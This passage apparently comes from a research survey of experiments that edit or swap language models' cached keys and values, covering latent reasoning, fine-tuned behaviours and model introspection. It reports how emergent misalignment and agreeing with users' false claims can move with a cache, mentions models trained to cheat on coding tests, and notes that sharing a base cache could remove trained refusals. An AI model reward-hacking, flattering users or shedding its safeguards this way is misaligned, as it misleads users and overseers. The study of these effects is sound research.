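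The rates are also unstable, because each is based on 24 trials. In the three experiments that include a patch in layer 20 just after the first token, a correct state fixed 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of wrong runs. A wrong state spoiled 87.5% of correct runs in one of these experiments but at most 67% in the other two. Spoiling still appears easier than fixing, though the gap may be smaller than the rates at the best layers indicate.

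Finally, the two runs have written different words by the time of the patch. A state copied from the "Naypyidaw" run to the "Yangon" run carries the identity of the other city, which may supply the right answer directly. The experiment therefore doesn't separate a hidden commitment from the effect of the word itself, whereas the study of numerical preference did so by keeping the "1" the same.

### Reasoning in vectors

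Some models have no written steps to change. *CODI* is a training method that teaches one model two ways of working at the same time: writing out its reasoning, and replacing the written steps with a fixed number of vectors that it feeds through its layers before answering. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer transformer in this way, with six such vectors. In the simplest task, the prompt gives three numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and the model has to compute

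$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 4, 6 and 9, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 25 and the answer $s_3$ is 226, which leaves 26.

A probe could read $s_2$ almost perfectly from all six vectors. To find out which ones the model used, Liang and Pan paired prompts with the same $x_3$ but different $s_2$, and copied the state at one position from one run to the other. In a separate experiment, they let the answer token attend only to the prompt and one of these positions.

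| Position | Answer becomes the donor's after a swap | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping the marker has a large effect because the model computes the later vectors from it, so the change spreads to all of them. When the later vectors are hidden, the marker has almost no effect because the answer token can't get $s_2$ from it directly. Swapping vector 5 alone does nothing because the earlier vectors still contain the recipient's value, but vector 5 is enough to support nearly half of the answers when the others are hidden. Someone who ran only one of these experiments would misjudge what these positions do.

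The swaps don't show whether the vectors contain $s_2$ or the finished answer, because the two prompts share $x_3$ and copying either would produce the donor's answer. To tell these apart, the researchers changed $x_3$ in the prompt and copied in the vectors from the original run. If the vectors had contained the finished answer, this would have restored the original answer, but accuracy didn't recover at all. The model therefore stores the intermediate result in the vectors and combines it with $x_3$ when it answers.

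With four or more steps, the vectors usually revealed only the last one or two intermediate results, even in chains of 31 steps. Liang and Pan trace this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only five results, so much of what came before no longer affects later results. Of the numbers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses information. After such a step, some distinct histories become Nerode equivalent, and the model no longer needs to distinguish them.

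When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, no step lost information. Accuracy fell sharply, and the last intermediate result could no longer be read from the vectors. So a model trained on written steps doesn't necessarily carry out all of them when it reasons without words. It may keep only as much of the chain as the answer requires, and fail when the answer requires every step.

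### Swapping states between passes

A looped transformer runs the same layers over the prompt several times before it answers. In one version, each pass computes

$$h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)} + e)$$

where $h^{(t)}$ contains a vector for every token after $t$ passes, $e$ is the prompt in vector form and $B$ is the stack of layers. This works like a recurrent network that receives the same input at every step, so researchers can change its memory between passes while leaving the prompt alone.

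In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models to follow chains of relations, such as from a person to an employer to a city. Each prompt gives the starting point and the relations. In the version above, the model keeps its current place in the chain at the final token and applies one more relation on each pass.

The researchers replaced the state at that final token in one chain (the recipient) with the state from a different chain (the donor) at the same pass. The model then applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's current place in 100% of test cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, although training had covered only eleven. This corresponds to 21 in the example with 13 and 8. If the copied state had simply contained the next result, the model would have given the donor's next result. The finding is strong evidence that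 the patch changed an intermediate step and that the model continued the calculation from there.

Other swaps used states from the same chain but from a different pass. On the sixth pass, for example, the model normally applies the sixth relation. When the researchers gave that relation's token its own state from a later pass, the model skipped it and applied the seventh. It skipped only one relation whether the state came from one pass later or four, which suggests that the state marks the relation as used. Restoring the previous relation's earlier state made the model apply that relation again. In a separate test beyond the training length, giving a relation the "used" state reduced correct steps to 9.4%. Adding one fixed direction to the state brought them back to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

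A second looped model receives the prompt only once and moves its intermediate results along the tokens of the chain. In this model, a probe can still read a result after it stops being useful. Several passes after the model had computed one result, Liang and colleagues could still decode it correctly 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a direction that separates new states from old ones raised that score to 0.698.

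These are three-layer models trained on artificial tasks, so larger models may organise their passes differently. But because these models write no text between the prompt and the answer, swapping their states can locate faults that would otherwise be hard to find. On chains much longer than those in training, the first model got only 5.5% of the twelfth to nineteenth steps right. Replacing the state at its final token with the one from a shorter version of the same chain raised this to 83.6%. The swap left the longer prompt and the states of all its relations unchanged, so most of the failure came from the model's record of its place in the chain.

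## Moving a fine-tuned model's cache into the original model

Most of the experiments so far copied memory between two runs of the same model. Copying it between two versions of a model can show where a trained behaviour arises. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to answer every English question in German. The training may have changed how the model chooses words as it writes. Or it may have changed how the model processes the prompt, so that the KV cache already makes German more likely before the answer begins.

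Loos and Eberle separated these explanations by having one version of the model process the prompt and the other generate the answer. Changing the input can't separate them, because both versions already receive the same text, and any change to it affects both how the prompt is processed and how the answer is generated.

### Two directions and three levels

The two versions share the same architecture and split text into the same tokens, so either one can continue from the other's cache. Giving the fine-tuned model's cache to the original tests whether the cache is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Giving the original's cache to the fine-tuned model tests whether that model relies on its own cache. Loos and Eberle did both at three levels:

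- **All prompt tokens but the last.** The writing model processes the last prompt token itself and adds its own cache entries from there on.
- **All prompt tokens.** The writing model still chooses the first word of the answer, but the other model then supplies the cache entries for the last prompt token.
- **All tokens, including the answer.** The writing model chooses every word, and the other model processes each chosen word and supplies its keys and values before the next choice.

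They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, and fine-tuned each on 12 tasks separately. They trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. The tasks fall into three groups:

- Four conventions: answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number.
- Four dispositions: agreeing with users' false claims, and three versions of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one area leads a model to give harmful answers in others.
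- Four capabilities: extracting data into JSON records, semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a tree of labelled intentions and details), and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

Each task had 43–150 test prompts, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each prompt under every condition.

### What moves with the cache

When the original models wrote from a fine-tuned model's cache, they generally adopted its conventions. The weakest case was lowercase writing in Qwen2.5, which appeared in about 48% of answers. The dispositions also largely transferred, provided the cache included at least the last prompt token. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when the whole cache came from the fine-tuned model.

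When the fine-tuned models wrote from the original model's cache instead, most conventions and dispositions disappeared. The trends were similar in Qwen3.5, although most of what the researchers moved in that model was a recurrent state.

A language model rated the answers for misalignment, and Loos and Eberle counted those that scored at least 4 out of 5 for "evil". Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold. All three figures for Qwen2.5 come from the same procedure, so they are good evidence that misalignment can move with the cache. But the share that moves, about two thirds here, could change with a different threshold.

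The capabilities depended mostly on the fine-tuned weights rather than the cache. When given a fine-tuned model's cache, the original models couldn't extract the records or parse the sentences, and only the phonetic transcription ability partly transferred. The fine-tuned models kept most of their skill when they generated text from the original model's prompt cache.

The table groups the behaviours by the results of the two tests.

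| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient in the original model** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen) | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment in Qwen when the last prompt token isn't moved | JSON extraction, semantic parsing, phonetic transcription |

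In the top right cell, the cache and the weights each seem to be enough to produce the behaviour. But the original Llama sometimes reasoned step by step even when told not to, so some of the behaviour that survived may not have come from the fine-tuning. In the bottom left cell, the behaviour needs both the altered cache and the altered weights. That result depends on where the experiment separates reading from writing, because misalignment transfers much better when the last prompt token's cache entries are transferred too.

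### Why capabilities stay behind

The original model can already write German when prompted to, so the cache only has to trigger an existing ability. Semantic parsing, by contrast, requires 117 labels for intentions and 77 for details, which appear only in the training data. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for the behaviours that move with the cache, fine-tuning may work like a learned steering vector that the model writes into its representation of the prompt.

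This describes only what ordinary fine-tuning puts into a cache, and a cache can hold more than that. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers trained cache entries specifically to improve reasoning and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models became much worse at JSON extraction and semantic parsing when the original model supplied the cache entries for the answer as well as the prompt. In semantic parsing, 17–41% of the answers got stuck repeating labels or brackets. This is weak evidence that the skill itself is in the cache, because mixing the two models may have disrupted text generation.

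*Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) found a similar result for mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with a LoRA adapter for maths solved 54.4% of 500 school-level problems using its own cache, and 49.8% when the original model had processed all but the last prompt token. With a second training run, the difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

Rajput aimed to save computation by having several specialised models share one cache. Loos and Eberle's results suggest this is risky, because sharing the original model's cache could remove a specialised model's trained refusals while preserving its trained skill, although it could also remove misalignment.

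Learned facts are a mixed case, because a model can attach a fact to a name as it processes the name, retrieve the fact just before it answers, or do both. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on the casts of invented films, then had them complete sentences about which actors had appeared together, using the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough.

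Nief and colleagues swapped weights because copying an activation also overwrites everything the model had computed up to that point, so the copy can't show whether a component retrieved the fact or only passed it on. Moving a cache similarly shows that the fine-tuned model's reading mattered, but not which weights were responsible.

### A few fixed tokens have most of the effect

To find out which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle moved the cache one token at a time, starting from the beginning of the prompt. They kept the answer text fixed and compared the writing model's next-word probabilities with those of the two unpatched models. Let $D_B$ be the average divergence from the original (base) model's probabilities and $D_F$ the average divergence from the fine-tuned model's. After moving the first $k$ tokens, the score is

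$$s(k) = \frac{D_B(k)}{D_F(k) + D_B(k)}$$

A score of 0 means the probabilities match the original model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. If $D_B$ is 0.6 and $D_F$ is 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score can mislead when a patch pushes the probabilities away from those of both models, because divergences of 5 and 5 give the same score of 0.5 as divergences of 0.1 and 0.1.

The score rose in jumps. In Qwen2.5, several behaviours moved sharply towards the fine-tuned model during the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message). These jumps came at the model's own name, "Qwen", and at parts of the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the speakers' turns). The user's words usually added little, but the markers between the user's message and the answer caused another jump, which was large for the dispositions.

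Qwen3.5 has no system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, almost the whole shift came from the last few template tokens. When the original model used the fine-tuned cache up to the end of the user's words, it still scored only 0.02–0.17.

These tokens are the same in every training example, so they give fine-tuning a consistent place to store a behaviour that applies to every prompt. But the order of the sweep may exaggerate the importance of early tokens. If two positions each hold enough information to produce the behaviour, the score will rise sharply at the first and barely change at the second.

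*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best token positions to intervene on depend on how widely a behaviour has spread. The researchers trained models to mention goblins under different system prompts, then replaced the residual stream in one layer with the original model's while the trained model read the prompt. If the behaviour appeared mainly under the system prompt used in training, replacing the system-prompt positions reduced it most. If it had spread to other system prompts, replacing the markers that introduce the assistant's answer had more effect. Models trained to cheat on coding tests showed a similar relationship, although the answer markers mattered more for most of them.

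### Stronger training changes the pattern

The main results come from fairly gentle training. Loos and Eberle repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 with higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step. At the usual rate of 0.00001, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when given the original model's cache. At ten times the usual rate, it still used German in 64% of answers, and at twenty times the usual rate, in 86%. The fine-tuned model's cache made the original model answer in German at all of these rates. The higher rates therefore moved the behaviour towards the top right cell of the table, where either the cache or the weights alone are enough to produce it.

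Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight directly, had this effect at lower learning rates. At the highest rate tested, the behaviour depended mostly on the weights. The fine-tuned model answered in German 97% of the time when using the original model's cache, whereas the original model did so only 21% of the time when using the fine-tuned model's cache.

Misalignment changed differently with full fine-tuning. The original model gave misaligned answers in at most 1% of cases when it wrote from the fine-tuned models' prompt cache, compared with 5–8% for the fine-tuned models themselves. The fine-tuned models' rate also dropped to at most 2% when they wrote from the original model's prompt cache. This puts misalignment in the bottom left cell, where the behaviour needs both the cache and the weights. A behaviour's place in the table therefore depends partly on the training method.

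An assistant model's cache can still have a large effect on the raw language model it was trained from, even though this training is much heavier. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. The prompt contained a long list of key–value pairs and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. The raw version usually repeated the question and never gave the value. When it continued from the assistant version's cache of the list and instruction, it answered correctly 91% of the time with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and 35% with about 32,000.

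The raw model processed the question itself, so the cache didn't contain a finished answer. But the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from better-stored pairs or from the stored instruction to return only the value.

The same study contains an apparent exception to the rule that conventions move with the cache. An older Qwen3 model began its answers with written reasoning and never reached the value within the eight tokens allowed. With the shortest prompts, a newer version gave the value directly in 80% of cases when continuing from the older model's cache, compared with 88% from its own, so the habit of reasoning first evidently didn't move. This may be because the newer model processed the question and the final template tokens itself. Loos and Eberle found that those final tokens matter most in Qwen3.5.

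### Moving a persona into another conversation

A system prompt can also change a model's behaviour without any training. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to play either a terse, deadpan nurse or Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding course. They asked both personas why a sourdough starter had died. At every step of the nurse's answer, they replaced the model's cache with the one from a separate run in which it played Priya.

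They counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "I'm so sorry". They also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls when the text repeats itself. Finally, they compared the hidden state in layer 28 with the average state for each persona. In the table, a positive number means the hidden state was closer to Priya's average.

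| Layers replaced | Hidden state | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 1–8 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

Replacing layers 9–20 transferred much of Priya's style with less repetition than replacing every layer. Three of the edits moved the hidden state about equally far towards Priya but produced very different texts, so the hidden state is a poor guide to what the model will write.

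Sun and colleagues also report that full replacement brought the cached value vectors closest to Priya's, with a score of 0.94 compared with 0.89 for replacing layers 9–20. This difference means little, because the score is similarity to Priya's run minus similarity to the nurse's, and the replaced vectors are exact copies of Priya's in both cases.

A higher phrase count also doesn't always mean a better portrayal of Priya. In a small test with longer answers, the model used 17.5 of her phrases per 100 words over the first 40 words when it simply played Priya, 16.7 with layers 9–20 replaced, and 28.3 with every layer replaced. Full replacement sometimes raised the count through repetition, producing text such as "three months, three months, three months", where "three months" is a phrase on the list.

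The larger problem, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the copied cache also contains the text Priya's run had already written. The nurse's run may have picked up Priya's phrases from that text, as it would from an ordinary prompt. Loos and Eberle avoided this problem because their donor model processed the words the recipient had written.

Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both runs processed the same tokens and differed only in the system prompt. The hidden state still moved towards Priya, by 3.60 for layers 9–20 and 2.83 for full replacement, so the copied text can't explain the whole shift. But the effect on the writing was smaller. Under the same slightly stricter phrase count, full replacement fell from 21.8 phrases per 100 words in the earlier experiment to 3.3 in the control, while layers 9–20 fell from 15.5 to 10.7. Much of full replacement's apparent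 success may therefore have come from Priya's own words.

The control also weakens the claim that replacing only layers 9–20 preserves lexical diversity. Diversity fell to 0.60 when only those layers were replaced, barely above the 0.57 for full replacement, perhaps because forcing both runs to use the same tokens made the text less fluent. The middle layers' advantage in transferring Priya's phrases is more robust, but it is based on ten short answers per condition, one pair of personas and one question about sourdough.

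## Changing a model's record of what it meant to say

A language model's internal state can favour a word before the model writes it, as the experiments on rhyming couplets showed. The keys and values from that moment stay in the cache. If someone later asks whether the model meant to say a particular word, it could use them to compare that word with what it had been about to say.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognize words they did not mean to say. Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and told it to answer at once with the word it thought of. Lindsey then filled in Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

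### Two ways to disown a word

Claude could recompute this answer by going back to the sentence, working out which word it would have given, and finding "bread" unlikely. Or it could recall the answer by consulting its state from before the reply, which already held a prediction of its next word.

Text often contains enough clues for a model to recognise words that aren't its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions into models' replies. ("Prefill" here means text that someone else puts into a reply, not the pass that fills the cache.) When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of the insertions that contradicted its usual preferences and never flagged its own text. Style mismatches mainly affected whether models flagged the text, and preference mismatches mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. But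 these tests changed only the input, so they can't show whether a model also consults its earlier state.

To find out, Lindsey left the text unchanged and added a vector for "bread" to the residual stream at the sentence's tokens. If Claude's judgment depends only on the words, "bread" will still be a strange response to a crooked painting. If it depends on Claude's earlier state, which now contains "bread", Claude may accept the word as its own.

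Lindsey made the vector by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Because the model was about to talk about bread at that point, the vector is a plausible stand-in for an intention to say the word.

### What changed Claude's answer

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words and tested the vector at five strengths in layers throughout the network. Another Claude model judged whether each answer disowned the inserted word. With the matching vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often across a range of layers, with the largest drop slightly more than halfway up the network. It also sometimes invented a reason for having thought of the word.

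Three checks help rule out simpler explanations:

- **A random concept.** Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word instead. The matching vector had a larger effect, so merely disturbing the state doesn't explain the drop.
- **Injection after the word.** Adding the matching vector at the question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" had no similar effect. The concept had to be present before the inserted word.
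- **Transcription.** With the same vector in place, Lindsey asked Claude to repeat the sentence, to make sure that the edit hadn't overwritten the text. Claude could still copy it accurately at moderate strengths.

These checks don't fully rule out recomputing. The vector also changed the sentence's cached keys and values, so Claude could still get "bread" by going back to the sentence and working out a fitting word. The transcription check shows that the wording survived, but a word association depends more on meaning than on wording. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between recomputing from the raw text and reading a finished intention. The experiment shows that Claude doesn't rely on the words alone, but it doesn't show how complete the stored intention is.

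Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops. Many others showed some effect, but the comparison uses each model's largest drop over all layers and strengths, so the small drops may be due to chance.

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. It did best when the injection was at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The same kind of edit at that layer had no effect on whether Claude disowned an inserted word, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. The injected-thought test is also weaker evidence about memory, because the injected vector was still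 active while Claude answered.

### Swapping the cached question after the reply

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) changed Llama-3.1-70B's cache after the model had finished its reply. They used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model had to answer and then judge whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

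The model probably had an intention it could consult. When G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt, Llama's choices of topic were much more concentrated than those of the version without assistant training.

In one test, they began the model's reply to the open question about food with text about haggis. Across five topics, the model's estimated probability that text had been inserted was 0.56–0.99. They then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's prompt with those from the haggis prompt, leaving the reply and its cached entries unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the reverse test, the model chose the food itself, and swapping in the haggis entries made it wrongly report that text had been inserted. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point where they made the swap.

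The swap worked even when it came after the reply, just as the model began to analyse what it had written. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with the cached prompt only when it has to give a verdict.

However, the swapped entries contain the question as well as any intention. After the swap, the model in effect sees an earlier request to describe haggis, which an answer about haggis fits. It would therefore give the same verdict whether it recalled a new intention or recomputed one from the new question. A better donor prompt would ask the same open question, but after an earlier remark that makes the model favour haggis. Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word is stronger on this point because Claude could still repeat the original sentence, although the vectors added in that experiment are less natural than entries from a real prompt.

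### Steering only while the model builds its cache

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, asked whether a model can tell that someone has changed its memory. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model processes and caches a fixed first exchange while the researchers add a steering vector for a concept, such as love or music, in layers 21–42.
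2. The researchers stop adding the vector.
3. The model processes a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought, and the fixed opening of a reply, "The answer is".
4. The researchers measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

The text is the same with and without the vector, and nothing intervenes on the model while it answers, so any difference in the answer must come from the cache.

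With this prompt alone, the vector raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the first message a document that explained how a cache carries earlier states forward and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the vector raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. By a rough calculation from these averages, the vector multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it.

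The document also lengthened the part of the cache that the vector altered, but meaningless text of the same length helped much less, so the document's content mattered. Without the vector, the probability stayed below 1%, so the document didn't simply persuade the model to say "yes".

The model couldn't identify what kind of change the researchers had made. It did about as well when they falsely wrote in the prompt that they had fine-tuned its weights. With most of the documents, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" got better results than an accurate question, and the vague question did best with the filler text. But a model could answer the vague question just by identifying which concept is active, without detecting any interference.

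### Which concept was in the cache?

In a second test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list each time, so a lingering tendency to say "love" wouldn't by itself produce the right number.

They measured success as mutual information, or how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the true concept. Perfectly identifying nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and random guessing would give 0. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. A different prompt produced the 39.9% result, and it gave 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 0.61 without it.

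Accuracy also varied widely between concepts, which an average doesn't show. With the best prompt, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. With the prompt from the yes-or-no test, it identified programming 99.7% of the time, partly because it chose programming in 43% of all trials. The results for love are better evidence of specific information in the cache, because the model chose love in 38.9% of the trials where it was the correct answer and in only 4.8% of all trials.

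These figures come from layer 62, where the researchers applied the model's final output step to its intermediate activations. Both the information about the concept and the signal for "yes" fell sharply in the last two layers. The cache therefore passed on more about the concept than the model's answers revealed. Even with the prompt that yielded the most information about the concept, the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

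### Other models and other questions

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test on two larger models. The table shows accuracy, the average of how often the model says "yes" after an injection and how often it says "no" without one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
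| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document that helped both Qwen models made Llama worse than chance, because Llama now said "yes" 97% of the time without an injection. These figures imply that it said "yes" only about 73% of the time with one. The altered cache still influenced the answer, but it made "yes" less likely when it should have made it more likely.

The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B questions unrelated to its internal state. The vector changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on easy factual questions and by at most 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. It changed the probability by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some documents, the confusing questions shifted more than the question about injection did, but with the explanatory document the injection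 question shifted more, by 39.1 points.

### Could the model just be less certain?

An added vector may make the model less confident of everything, which would explain the shifts on unrelated questions. Since the model's usual answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is a firm "no", any loss of confidence will look like detection.

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, tested this on 14 open models by measuring the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". Injected vectors tended to shrink large gaps towards zero, whichever answer the model had favoured. On average across models, the gap shifted no more for the question about injection than for unrelated factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. Sridharan also found that no model said "yes" significantly more readily when asked about the injected concept than when asked about a different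 one.

Sridharan also argues that this effect can be hard to see in probabilities when the questions are easy. If a vector raises the gap by 3, the probability of "yes" rises from 27% to 88% when the gap starts at −1, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% when it starts at −10. The results on easy factual questions in the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore don't rule out a general shift. If "yes" was unlikely enough to begin with, even an 80-fold rise in its odds could change its probability by less than 0.2 percentage points.

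A member of the Pearson-Vogel team commented on Sridharan's post that Sridharan had left the vector on while the models answered. This adds noise to the answer and can make a model name the concept without remembering anything. That objection doesn't apply to *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which added vectors only at the tokens of one earlier sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift towards "yes" was almost identical for questions about injection and for factual questions, with a correlation of 0.999 across settings. This general shift explained all of the small model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection.

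A loss of confidence can't explain everything in the larger models, because even a complete loss would bring the probability of "yes" only to about 50%. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy of 88.6% means it must have answered "yes" at least 77% of the time after an injection and at most 23% without one. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors.

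G. and Lindsey also tested this explanation in their experiment with swapped questions. They split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions in which Llama represents surprise and uncertainty, and a remainder. Adding only the part along those directions left the model's verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect.

### An alarm that doesn't say what is wrong

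A model might instead detect that something in its earlier state is unusual without being able to tell what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue for this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both often reported detecting a thought, and neither did so without an injection. But 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers about which concept it was were "apple", whatever the injected concept.

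In another test, steering stopped at the end of the user's question. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but with vectors in the middle and later layers it named the concept much less often. This suggests that many of the correct names had come from the continuing vector rather than from memory. With vectors in the earlier layers tested, stopping made no significant difference to the naming rate, so some information about the concept may have survived in the cache.

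Qwen's reports of injected thoughts may also be less specific to injection than they seem. At one of the settings where the test worked best, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether they had given it the feeling of hands, and in 29% of trials it said it could feel them. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, but some of those reports probably come from a tendency to agree with strange claims about itself.

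Hahami and colleagues found that a model can also locate a disturbance. They injected a vector at one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the vector was injected in one of the first few layers. The same model's yes-or-no answers showed no detection. A general shift towards "yes" wouldn't help the model pick the right sentence, so the memory must contain information about where the change was. But the model could locate a change without being able to identify the concept involved.

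### Recalling a concept or recognising a change

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could identify some concepts after the steering had stopped, which is the best evidence that models can use the content of an earlier state. A signal that only indicated something was unusual couldn't have let the model pick "love" from a shuffled list of nine options.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as something that happened to it. If traces of "love" remain in the cache, the model may choose "love" because it is the most active concept on the list, much as it might if the word had appeared in the conversation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model can report which concept the researchers injected. The result is still informative about how models use memory, because the cache carried the concept forward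 and a later answer depended on it.

Content also mattered in Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word. Changing Claude's earlier state made it more willing to accept "bread", and a matching concept had a larger effect than a random one. An alarm that only registered something strange in that state would have given Claude more reason to disown the word. Claude must therefore have used some information about what its earlier state contained, whether a stored intention or an altered impression of the sentence.

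In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that detecting an injected concept and identifying it depend on partly different circuits, and that detection doesn't reduce to a shift along a single direction. A model could therefore have one mechanism that detects interference regardless of content and another that reads what its memory contains. The wording of the question could determine which one affects the answer.

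## How memory interventions mislead, and the controls that catch it

Several language models changed their answers when researchers disturbed their memory, whatever the disturbance contained. An edit can therefore affect behaviour even when its content is irrelevant. It can also seem to work for the wrong reason, or fail even though the model uses the part that was edited.

### States that no input produces

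An edited memory state can be unnatural even when every value in it comes from a natural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a memory holds two numbers, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The donor's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (0, 1). If a researcher copies only the first number from the donor, the recipient's state becomes (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also reports that three common editing methods all moved states away from their natural distribution.

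An off-distribution state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but misleading if it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use. In another of their examples, three units take a state of four numbers as input. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of those numbers, or zero if the sum is negative. The network classifies the state as A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the state.

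| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

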